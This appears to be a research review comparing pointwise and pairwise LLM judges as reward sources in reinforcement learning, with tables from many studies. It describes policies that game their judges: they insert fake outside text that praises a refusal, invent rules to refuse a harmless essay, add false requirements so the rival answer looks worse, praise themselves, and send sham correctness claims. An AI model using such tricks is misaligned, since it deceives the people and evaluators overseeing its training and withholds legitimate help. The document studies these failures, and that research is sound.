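Stable cycles make a ranking depend on the choice of opponents. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with a higher score has a better chance against every opponent, so any reference answer gives the same ranking. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each reference gives a different winner:

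| Reference answer | Beats the reference | Loses to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | B |
| B | A | C |
| C | B | A |

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each answer is scored by comparing it with C, B ranks above A, even though A beats B directly. Using more opponents doesn't necessarily help. Against four opponents, three like B and one like C, an answer like A wins 75% of its comparisons. An answer like C wins only 12.5%, counting a tie as half a win, although it would beat A directly.

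If a pairwise judge ranks model A above B, B above C, and C above A, a developer could improve a model's leaderboard position by influencing which opponents it faces, without changing its answers. Such cycles also complicate training, because the policy's opponents change as it learns.

### When one answer changes how the judge reads another

A pairwise judge receives its instructions, the prompt and both answers as a single text. Labels show where each answer begins, but the model doesn't process the answers separately. Most language models process text from left to right, so the model's internal representation of the second answer depends on the first. The verdict comes after both answers and can draw on anything in either, so a statement in one can affect how the judge assesses the other.

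Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 judged two answers to a math problem: how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10? The first assistant correctly answered 19. The second worked through the problem at length, miscounted and answered 20. GPT-4 had instructions to solve the problem independently first, but it reproduced the second assistant's working, including the mistake, and marked the correct answer as wrong. When given the question alone, it answered 19.

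A pointwise judge might also have accepted the wrong solution, but it would have scored the correct answer without seeing the faulty working. In a pairwise comparison, a persuasive mistake can improve the verdict on the answer that contains it and also damage the verdict on the other.

The judge can also confuse the two answers. In another example from the same paper, a user asked for five ideas for turning artworks into activities for children, then for a detailed plan for the second idea. Each assistant had given its own list. One wrote a plan for the second idea on its list, but GPT-4 checked the plan against the other assistant's list and called it irrelevant. Zheng and colleagues attribute the mistake to a prompt that separated the follow-up question from the first part of the conversation.

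These examples show that the effect exists but not how often it occurs. Tripathi and colleagues provide a rough measure from a related task, in which a judge ranked three answers at once. They kept answers A and B in the same order and replaced only the third answer. The table shows how often this reversed the judge's preference between A and B:

| Judge | Third answer shown last | Third answer shown first |
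|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing the third answer had a larger effect when that answer was listed first, as expected if earlier text affects how the model reads what follows. But the team doesn't report how often the preference reversed when the judge repeated a ranking with nothing changed, so some of these changes may be random. Rankings of three answers may also be more sensitive than comparisons of two.

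In the PREPAIR experiments by Jeong and colleagues, nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain came from hiding the other answer while it assessed each one.

Swapping the answers does not remove this weakness, because the judge reads both texts in either order and a misleading statement can affect both verdicts. Giving the judge a reliable solution may help more. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases with the standard prompt. Asking it to reason first reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced it to 3. Reference solutions are rarely available for open-ended tasks.

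A policy can learn to exploit a pairwise judge when one answer affects how the judge sees the other, whereas a constant position bias gives it nothing to learn. With a pointwise judge, a policy can earn more reward only by making its own answer look better, but with a pairwise judge it can also make the other answer look worse, for example by stating false standards that the other answer fails to meet. This could work even if positions are random and the policy doesn't know what the other answer contains. At least one trained policy has learned to exploit a pairwise judge this way.

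## What happens when a policy is trained against each kind of judge?

Policies have learned to exploit both kinds of judge. In the closest direct comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned pointwise and pairwise judges on verdicts from the same gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies against them with GRPO.

The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a verdict immediately, while others, with up to 8 billion parameters, wrote out their reasoning first. The team first trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then rewarded them for matching its verdicts.

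Most of the experiments used pointwise judges and three starting policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B). The pairwise experiments used only 8-billion-parameter judges and one starting policy, Llama 3.1 8B.

### Judges that answer immediately

Every policy trained against a pointwise judge without reasoning eventually hacked it. Most of these policies reached the maximum reward of 9, while their gold scores peaked and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, much as they did with larger scalar models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. Adding a KL penalty didn't help at any of the four strengths the team tried.

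The team also gave the largest judge a list of criteria that the gold judge had written for each prompt. This brought its scores closer to the gold judge's on a fixed test set, but policies still learned to exploit it.

The pairwise judge that gave its verdicts immediately agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs. But the policy trained on those verdicts still showed severe reward hacking when the team compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. Seeing a second answer was not enough to keep this judge from being exploited.

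### Judges that reason first

Training against pointwise reasoning judges seemed to go much better. The policies earned almost the maximum reward from the training judge, and their gold scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

When the team read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge. In one example, a user asked for an essay about habits that lead to success. The Llama policy refused, citing an invented rule against such writing. It then added text that seemed to come from outside the answer, which stated the rule and praised the refusal. The gold judge treated the rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. The policy used the same strategy throughout the 100 answers the team inspected.

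The team had already told the judges to give very low scores to answers written to manipulate them. The team then tried several more specific warnings, but gpt-oss-120b still did not detect the trick.

These policies were reward hacking, because refusing to write a harmless essay is plainly a bad answer. The gold scores never showed overoptimisation, so they had stopped measuring quality. A rising gold score is reassuring only if the gold judge still gives bad answers low scores.

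### A trick aimed at the other answer

The policy trained against the pairwise reasoning judge also scored highly with the gold judge. Its answers contained repeated claims about their own quality and false signals that the text had ended. They also restated the user's request with requirements the user had never made. The policy's answer met these requirements, but the competing answer had been written without them, so it could look incomplete.

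Both policies made up rules. The pointwise-trained policy used them to excuse not answering, while the pairwise-trained policy used them to make the competing response look worse.

The deception also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative writing prompts and 500 hard prompts on subjects such as software and mathematics. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a baseline model, and tended to treat the invented requirements as part of the user's request. The benchmark reports scores with and without a correction for style features such as length and formatting.

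| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative writing, uncorrected | Hard prompts, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against pointwise judge | 89.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 34.4 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 | 31.8 | 8.7 |

After pairwise training, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored about as well as o3, a far stronger model from OpenAI. Without the style correction, the policy beat every other model in the comparison. Nemotron, a model of the same generation with 70 billion parameters, scored far lower.

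### Why the benchmark scores don't rank the judges

Both policies earned their scores on hard prompts largely by deceiving GPT-4.1. The pairwise-trained policy's higher score, 86.2 against 39.1, therefore mainly reflects more effective deception.

The comparison doesn't show that pairwise judges are easier to exploit either. The pairwise judge had 8 billion parameters and the pointwise judge had 4 billion. Arena-Hard-V2 is also a pairwise test, so only the pairwise-trained policy had trained on the kind of task used in the benchmark. A pointwise benchmark might have favoured the pointwise-trained policy.

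The pointwise-trained policy nevertheless did almost as well on creative writing. A false rule against writing may also help in a comparison, because any competing response that contains the requested story then appears to break the rule.

Liu and colleagues also ran only one pairwise setting, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, because pairwise training took about six times as long. The other two starting policies did not reach similar benchmark scores after training against pointwise reasoning judges, which they attribute to differences between the starting models. We therefore can't tell how much of the pairwise result depended on Llama 3.1 8B.

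In a second direct comparison, Jia, Yang and colleagues (*Writing-Zero*, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model at Alibaba to write creatively, once against a scalar reward model and once against a pairwise judge. They report steadier improvement and less reward hacking with the pairwise judge.

However, their two runs differed in more than the number of answers the judge read. The pairwise judge first wrote criteria for the prompt and a critique of both answers, while the scalar model only output a number. The pairwise run also used a different reward, giving an answer +1 if it beat another randomly chosen answer from its group and −1 otherwise. Any of these differences could explain the result.

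Jia and colleagues also describe a familiar problem with scalar rewards in creative writing, where models append long explanations of how well they have met the request, even when they haven't. Policies can therefore learn self-praise from scalar rewards as well as from judges that reason or compare.

### Does reasoning make a judge harder to exploit?

Liu and colleagues found that reasoning made a large difference to gold scores, but only under certain conditions. The table compares six of their pointwise judges. Agreement with the gold judge is scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

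| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate verdict | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, immediate verdict, with gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Low, with reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, never imitated the gold judge | 85.1 | Low, with reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, never imitated the gold judge | 86.0 | Low, with reward hacking |
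| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 85.9 | High, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 89.3 | High, through deception |

Only the judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning produced policies with high gold scores. Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set doesn't explain this. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning had a slightly lower agreement rate than the 14-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately, and its rate was less than one point higher than that of the same model trained without imitation.

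A likely explanation is that these judges also learned the gold judge's mistakes. A trick that fooled the smaller judge would then fool the gold judge too, so the policy could learn to exploit the gold judge without ever receiving a reward from it. The experiments don't test this, but it would explain both the high scores and the poor answers.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. The team trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on short, medium and long reasoning from the gold judge. These versions wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before giving a score. Policies hacked the judge with the shortest reasoning most severely, and policies trained against the judge with the longest reasoning earned the highest gold scores.

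Raychev and colleagues found nearly the opposite with pairwise judges of short stories. At every size, their reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs than judges that answered immediately. But policies trained against the immediate judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their advantage across all eight averaged 126 Elo points, enough to win about 67% of comparisons.

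Raychev and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges only for reaching the right verdict. Liu and colleagues did the same with some of their judges, but trained others to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues had no such reasoning to imitate, because their gold judge also answered immediately. In both studies, then, the policies with the highest gold scores were trained against judges that reached their verdicts in the same way as the gold judge.

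Given that pattern, the gold judge in the story experiments may also have favoured some policies for reasons other than quality. Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger judge compare 80 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair from each kind of training. It preferred the story from the policy trained against an immediate judge in 42 pairs, close to half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy trained against an immediate judge began with the same line when the policy was at its peak.

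More training can make a judge more accurate on fixed pairs but less useful as a source of reward. One 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy, according to the gold judge.

### How accuracy affects the depth of hacking

Accuracy on a fixed test set does have some predictive value when the judges are less alike. Wang trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, using pointwise judges in 12 policy-judge pairings. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and estimated whether the solution was right.

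The study measured each judge's accuracy before training as the chance that it rated a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. It set each judge's acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions, then tracked how many wrong ones it accepted. These are the results for the smaller policy:

| Judge | Accuracy before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 |
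|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |

To compare judges that started from different error rates, Wang defined the depth of hacking as the rise in error rate during training divided by the largest rise possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 16% to 47%, which is 31 of a possible 84 percentage points, or a depth of 0.37. For OLMo 2 1B, the depth was 0.99.

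Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between accuracy and depth was −0.69, so policies tended to hack the more accurate judges less deeply. The 95% interval is wide (−0.94 to −0.14) because there were few pairings, and several of them shared a judge or a policy.

The results don't settle whether the judge's own accuracy matters more than the gap in ability between judge and policy. Over all 12 pairings, neither clearly predicted the speed of hacking, and statistical tests couldn't separate the two explanations for speed or depth. Two comparisons of speed do contradict the idea that the gap matters more. In one, the smaller policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge about 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter one, even though the gap was wider in the first pairing.

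Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but size alone did not reliably predict how easily a judge was fooled across families. The judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different family, had depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

Some of the mistakes that judges accepted looked ordinary. In one solution, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted it. A filter for strange text would not catch an error like this.

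These were small models that judged without reasoning, on a single type of task. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested stronger judges on open-ended questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and scientific questions. An LLM judge read one answer at a time and marked each item on a checklist as met or not met. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge.

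Three newer models formed a reference panel. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both. During training, the team counted how many of the items that the training judge had just begun to mark as met were rejected by all three panel models.

| Training judge | Subject | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
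|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

In total, the weaker judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the stronger one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained against the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the policy trained against the stronger judge kept improving until training ended.

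Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer covered only part of an item, didn't state the required point, or merely mentioned the right topic. The stronger judge did so less often.

Even gpt-oss-120b couldn't correct for what the checklists left out. Without the checklists, strong judges preferred the untrained model's answers. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

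### When a more accurate judge is easier to exploit

A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers isn't always harder to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that language models checked mathematical answers more accurately than fixed rules did on a test set, but were more vulnerable to reward hacking in training.

A judge's procedure can matter more than its size. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model judge its own answers to school math problems, then trained it on the verdicts with DPO. The model had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

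Larger judges and judges from other families also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after it was trained, although they were not used in the training. A judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after. A panel of three judges from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers when all three had to approve.

When the same model had to commit to its own solution before using the answer it was judging, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. Telling it to recompute the answer hadn't achieved this, apparently because the proposed answer influenced the calculation.

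In a pairwise comparison, the second answer is less useful for catching mistakes than an independent solution would be. During GRPO, the same policy often writes both answers, so both may contain the same mistake. If they do, the judge has to choose between two wrong answers and will likely pick the more convincing one.

The policy's ability also limits this kind of hacking. A judge can't accept more wrong answers than the policy writes, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the policy reason step by step, it started with 84% accuracy and the gap after training was about 9 percentage points, compared with 74 points in the main experiment.

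### Which mistake will a policy find first?

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never discovers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether measurements taken before training could predict which weakness a policy exploits first. The judges compared a single answer with a known correct one, and the weaknesses were 14 kinds of reply that a judge might accept even though they contained no real solution, such as a bare claim to be correct.

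Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two rates to get what they call exposure:

exposure = share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

The expected number of times a trick is rewarded per training step is the number of answers per step, times the fraction of answers that contain the trick, times the probability that it fools the judge. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and fools it 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The first trick should spread sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

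Only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the starting policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, contained one of these tricks. The team therefore added examples of the tricks to the policy's fine-tuning data in varying amounts, so that some became more common than others. They then trained the policy with GRPO against seven judges.

Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that trick in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's rate of producing it did so in only 2. The team also ran six tests with just two tricks in the fine-tuning data, where either the acceptance rate or the production rate pointed to the wrong trick. Exposure predicted the right one in all six.

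A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit, partly because accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how a judge handles replies that are rare before training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* compares a fine-tuned judge with the model it was built from. On the policy's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original model was 93.3% accurate. But the fine-tuned judge accepted one of the empty replies on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

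Difficulty mattered too. All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on problems that the policy usually got wrong. The team's version of GRPO gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 2.47 if it is the only one the judge accepts in a group of eight, but about 0.54 if the judge accepts six. A successful trick therefore affects training much more when the policy rarely earns a reward by solving the problem.

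Exposure predicts only which trick wins first, because the rates change during training. In four of the six tests with two tricks, the judge accepted the trick that lost at first more often than the one that won. In three of those four tests, the trick that lost at first later took over.

The same reasoning may explain why gold scores rose suddenly after 700 steps or more in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The policy probably produces elaborate deceptions only rarely at first, so it may need many steps to generate enough rewarded examples. This reasoning would also explain why policies trained against the same judge ended up with different benchmark scores, since each starting model has its own tendencies.

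Nobody has tested this prediction with a pairwise judge. The chance of winning a comparison would replace the chance of acceptance, and it would depend on the other answer. A trick that beats honest answers gains nothing on average against an answer that uses the same trick, so its win rate would fall as more of the competing answers used it.

### How much depends on the judge's quality, and how much on its format?

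Pointwise judges differ greatly from one another. By the end of training, the judges in Wang's table accepted between 47% and 99% of wrong answers, and the weaker of the two checklist judges gave seven times as many undeserved credits as the stronger. No experiment has shown that reading two answers instead of one makes a difference this large.

Liu and colleagues also found that using a pairwise judge instead of a scalar one did not change the broad outcome. When judges gave immediate verdicts, policies hacked both kinds, and the gold judge detected it. When judges had learned to reason by imitation, policies exploited the gold judge as well as the training judge. Whether the judge reasoned, and how it learned to, mattered more than whether it scored responses individually or compared them.

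The judge's format affected what the policies learned. Only the pairwise-trained policy learned to add requirements that counted against the competing answer, and its tricks worked on a much wider range of benchmark prompts. This is a reason not to assume that showing a judge a second answer makes it harder to exploit, although a single policy is little evidence of how often this happens.

The best-matched comparison is between the two 8-billion-parameter judges that answered immediately. Both started from the same model, learned from the same gold judge and were used to train Llama 3.1 8B. Policies hacked both severely. The results don't show which judge failed sooner, because the gold judge scored single answers in one case and compared answers with GPT-4o's in the other. The rewards also differed, with average scores in one case and win rates in the other, so a difference in speed could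 have come from the rewards instead of the judges.

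## Does rewarding win rates instead of scores slow reward hacking?

To test whether the reward itself matters, an experiment has to keep the same judge and change only how its verdicts become rewards. Wang and colleagues did this for *Pref-GRPO*, their method for training image generators on win rates.

### The same scores, two rewards

The team trained FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. One run used scores from UnifiedReward, a pointwise image judge, as the reward. The scores kept rising, but the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. In another run, which used the pointwise judge HPSv2, the colours became heavily oversaturated and image quality collapsed at around step 160.

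The team then went back to UnifiedReward, which still scored one image at a time, and converted the scores in each group to win rates, counting the higher of two scores as a win. This change alone greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. The full version of Pref-GRPO also replaces the judge with UnifiedReward-Think, which judges two images together.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Average UnifiedReward score |
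|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 |

UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images match their prompts, and neither supplied any reward during training. Converting the scores to win rates added 0.70 points on UniGenBench and 0.85 on GenEval. Replacing the judge added another 5.14 and 2.40, so most of the improvement in following prompts came from the new judge.

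The conversion mainly improved how the images looked, and the evidence for that is a set of example images. The study also used three automatic measures of image quality that weren't part of training, but they don't detect this kind of damage. All three rose in the HPSv2 run, even though the images were oversaturated and the UniGenBench score fell from 61.30 to 58.77. Human ratings would have shown how much hacking the conversion prevented.

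The policy trained on win rates finished with a higher UnifiedReward score than the policy trained directly on those scores, 3.20 against 3.14. The difference is small, but it suggests that the first policy raised its score in ways that relied less on darkening the image, rather than simply raising it less.

### Do tightly clustered scores cause the hacking?

Wang and colleagues blame reward hacking on an "illusory advantage". Images made for the same prompt tend to look alike, so a pointwise judge gives them nearly equal scores. GRPO then divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, which turns trivial gaps into large advantages. As a result, the policy optimizes for minor features that raise the judge's score. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1, which the team says makes training less sensitive to small errors in the scores.

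The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation, because GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation. The table shows two invented groups of four answers, one with tightly clustered scores and one with an outlier. The answers rank in the same order in both groups, so their win rates are the same.

| Answer | Clustered score | Advantage | Score with outlier | Advantage | Win rate in either group | Advantage |
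|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.03 | +1.34 | 9.0 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 6.02 | +0.45 | 6.2 | −0.50 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | 6.01 | −0.45 | 6.1 | −0.58 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 6.00 | −1.34 | 6.0 | −0.66 | 0 | −1.34 |

For the clustered scores, a lead of 0.01 earns the same advantage with or without the conversion to win rates. This is partly because GRPO scales the advantages in a group so that their squares average 1, unless every answer gets the same reward. Other conversions therefore can't make the advantages smaller overall either, as long as the rewards still differ.

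Converting scores to win rates can change how advantages are distributed within a group. In the group with an outlier, it cuts the top answer's advantage from 1.73 to 1.34. In a group of eight, a single very high score can produce an advantage of up to 2.65, while the highest win rate produces 1.53 if there are no ties. If UnifiedReward occasionally gave a dark image an exceptional score, win rates would have reduced that image's influence by up to 42%. The image would still have had the largest advantage in its group, so training would still have favoured it.

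Evidence from other judges also casts doubt on clustering as the cause. Bai and colleagues trained an image editor against each of two pointwise judges. By step 300, the standard deviation of scores within each group had fallen by 14.9% with their own judge and by 50.5% with EditScore-72B. Yet the two trained editors did almost equally well, scoring 4.52 and 4.51 on one benchmark and within 0.03 points of each other on two more. In the Pref-GRPO experiments, policies did hack the judge with the more tightly clustered scores sooner, but the two judges, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward, differ in many other ways.

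### When clustering does matter

Clustered scores are a problem if the judge is noisy. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a judge score the same group of answers several times. In the example they show, an answer's score varied between repeats about as much as scores varied between answers, so the order of the answers was largely random. GRPO would still have trained the policy on that order.

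Win rates calculated from those scores would have the same problem, since they depend only on how the scores rank the answers. A judge that compares answers directly may rank them more reliably, but that improvement would come from changing the judge rather than from rewarding win rates.

Clustering also matters when developers add a second reward. For example, Yang and colleagues gave a bonus of 1 to answers in the required format. Suppose three correctly formatted answers score 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, and a fourth scores 0.80 and breaks the format. After adding the bonus, GRPO gives the three valid answers almost identical advantages, from 0.55 to 0.60, so the policy learns little about which of them is best. If win rates replace scores, their advantages range from 0.11 to 0.99. The wider spread of win rates does help here, because it keeps the format bonus from obscuring differences in quality.

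### Which answers does each reward favour?

Suppose that a pointwise judge scores every answer, and that each answer competes against the same k opponents, with scores s₁ to sₖ. The win rate of an answer with score s is

W(s) = (number of opponents with a score below s) / k

Raising s can add wins but never remove any. The answer with the highest score therefore also has the highest win rate, though others may share it. The same holds if the Bradley-Terry model turns each gap into a chance of winning:

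W(s) = [σ(s − s₁) + … + σ(s − sₖ)] / k

Every term increases with s. If the judge gives its highest score to a very dark image, that image is the best answer under both rewards. Converting scores to win rates can change how quickly a policy learns to produce that image and what it produces along the way, but it doesn't correct the judge's mistake.

This also limits the claim that win rates are robust to small biases. Suppose that scores are spread evenly over a range of one point and that darkening an image adds 0.1 to its score. The darker image overtakes a rival in about one comparison in ten, so its win rate also rises by about 0.1 on average. Scores and win rates have the same spread in this example, so darkening earns about the same advantage under both rewards, even though it doesn't change the outcome of most comparisons.

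Wang and colleagues tested robustness to errors by reversing 10% of the pairwise judge's verdicts at random. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. But random reversals don't favour any particular style, so the test provides little evidence about robustness to a consistent bias towards dark images.

Rewarding win rates against a fixed set of opponents limits reward hacking in one way, because once an answer beats them all, a higher score earns nothing more. If a policy already beat every opponent by making its images somewhat dark, making them darker would not increase its reward, whereas it would if the policy were trained on scores. Pref-GRPO doesn't have this limit, because it compares each image with others that the policy has just produced, and those become darker too.

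The two rewards can also rank a risky strategy differently. Suppose one way of writing always scores 6, while another scores 9 a third of the time and 5 otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 6.3. But against opponents that all score 5.5, the first wins every time and the second only a third of the time. Win rates therefore discourage tricks that occasionally earn a huge score but usually fail. If the policy learns to make the trick work every time, it earns a high reward under both.

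This may partly explain the milder drift in the image experiment. Early in training, a policy can't fully control how its images turn out, and an occasional extreme score has more influence when scores are the reward than when win rates are. To test this, researchers would have to publish the scores within each group and continue both runs until the images stopped changing.

### Large gains for agents, with a different judge

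No comparable experiment on text keeps the judge's scores the same and changes only whether the policy is rewarded with those scores or with win rates computed from them. Several studies have trained policies on comparisons between answers and reported better results, but they also changed the judge's input. Win rates don't always prevent reward hacking, since the policy that Liu and colleagues trained on a pairwise judge's win rates still hacked the judge.

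The largest gains come from Zhang and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips and write research reports using search tools. Their judge, Qwen3-Max, compared answers in a knockout tournament. Rewards fell in equal steps by final rank, from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst. If there are no ties, each reward equals the win rate the answer would get from a judge that ranks the answers consistently.

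Two judges, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max, compared the model's answers with a fixed set from stronger commercial models. On 250 travel tasks, the policy trained on rankings won 41.8% of comparisons, averaged across the two judges. A policy trained with GRPO on scores won 16.4%, no more than the model had won before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-Max was also the training judge, so only one of the two judges was independent of training. The verdicts agreed with people's in 73.9% of the cases checked.

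The two policies differed in more than the reward. The judge received only the final answer when scoring, but when comparing, it also received the reasoning and tool calls that led to each answer, and it judged every pair in both orders.

A test with groups of two answers helps separate these effects. In a group that small, GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether the reward is a score or a win, so converting scores to wins can't make any difference. The policy trained on wins in these groups still won 20.8% of comparisons, above the 16.4% for training on scores. The gain must have come from something else, such as the judge's extra information, the second answer or chance.

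The team also kept the pairwise judge fixed and tried five ways of using its comparisons to rank each group of eight answers. On the travel tasks, comparing each answer with a single reference led to a win rate of 27.8%, and comparing every pair led to 32.9%. A knockout tournament seeded by an earlier round of comparisons reached 32.5% with half as many comparisons as comparing every pair. Win rates differed by up to five points between methods, but all five were at least 11 points higher than the win rate from training on scores.

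On research tasks, the policy trained on rankings won 64.3% of comparisons and the one trained on scores won 25.2%, counting only finished answers. The policies differed more in how often they finished. The one trained on rankings finished 99 of 100 tasks. The one trained on scores finished only 17, down from 32 before reinforcement learning, because it usually ran out of space before it could answer.

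### What a judge outside training found

Yang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison for *Tournament-GRPO*. Every method used the same starting policy, training prompts, checklists and judge model, Qwen2.5-72B. The team's main results also come from that judge, so they aren't independent, but a different model, Qwen3-30B, assessed the policies at step 600. All scores are out of 100.

| Training reward | Training judge, step 600 | Unseen judge, step 600 | Training judge, step 1,100 |
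|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.13 | 14.12 | n/a |
| GRPO, one overall score | 38.60 | 30.45 | 32.14 |
| GRPO, checklist scores | 42.79 | 24.22 | 41.20 |
| GDPO, checklist scores | 40.61 | 33.53 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 35.50 | 50.57 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 52.28 | 38.71 | 47.81 |
| Four knockout tournaments | 46.33 | 43.06 | 55.04 |

At step 600, the policy trained on win rates was ahead of every policy trained on scores according to both judges, though its lead over the best of them was only two points under the unseen judge. By step 1,100, the policy trained with GDPO had caught up. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises each part of a reward separately before combining them, so a part with a narrow spread still counts.

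GDPO and the GRPO run above it in the table used the same kind of checklist scores, but GDPO did nine points better under the unseen judge. The change in how scores were handled made a bigger difference than switching from GDPO to win rates over all pairs, although switching to four knockout tournaments added slightly more. A developer getting poor results from raw scores may be able to fix the problem without a pairwise judge.

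The GRPO run with checklist scores also shows why independent evaluation matters. Among the score-based methods, the training judge rated it best and the unseen judge rated it worst. The model probably learned to score well with the training judge in ways that the unseen judge didn't rate highly, although it still improved on the starting model.

The policies trained on tournaments did best under the unseen judge, and all four tested with it beat the policy trained on all pairs. This is further evidence that how comparisons are turned into rewards matters, even when the judge stays the same. The paper's headline gain of 4.52 points is less informative because it comes from the training judge. It also measures the lead over the all-pairs run rather than over GDPO, which did slightly better than the all-pairs run.

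Yang and colleagues trained each policy only once, and some of the differences look like noise. Running three tournaments per prompt instead of four raised the training judge's score by six points at step 600 and lowered it by seven at step 1,100. On a separate medical benchmark, the gaps were small. The policy trained on win rates scored 51.69, the best score-based policy 50.55 and the starting model 47.26.

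### Better role-play, worse answers

In both studies above, training on comparisons might have improved the policy without making it any less prone to hacking. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, provide a more direct test, because they measured something that got worse during training. They trained small models to play characters such as the poet Li Bai. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 5 for how well they matched the character's style and, separately, for whether their content was reasonable. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter model:

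| Training | Character style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.11 |
| GRPO on scores | 4.88 | 2.51 |
| Comparisons | 4.97 | 2.81 |
| Comparisons, with a reward for variety | 4.99 | 2.60 |

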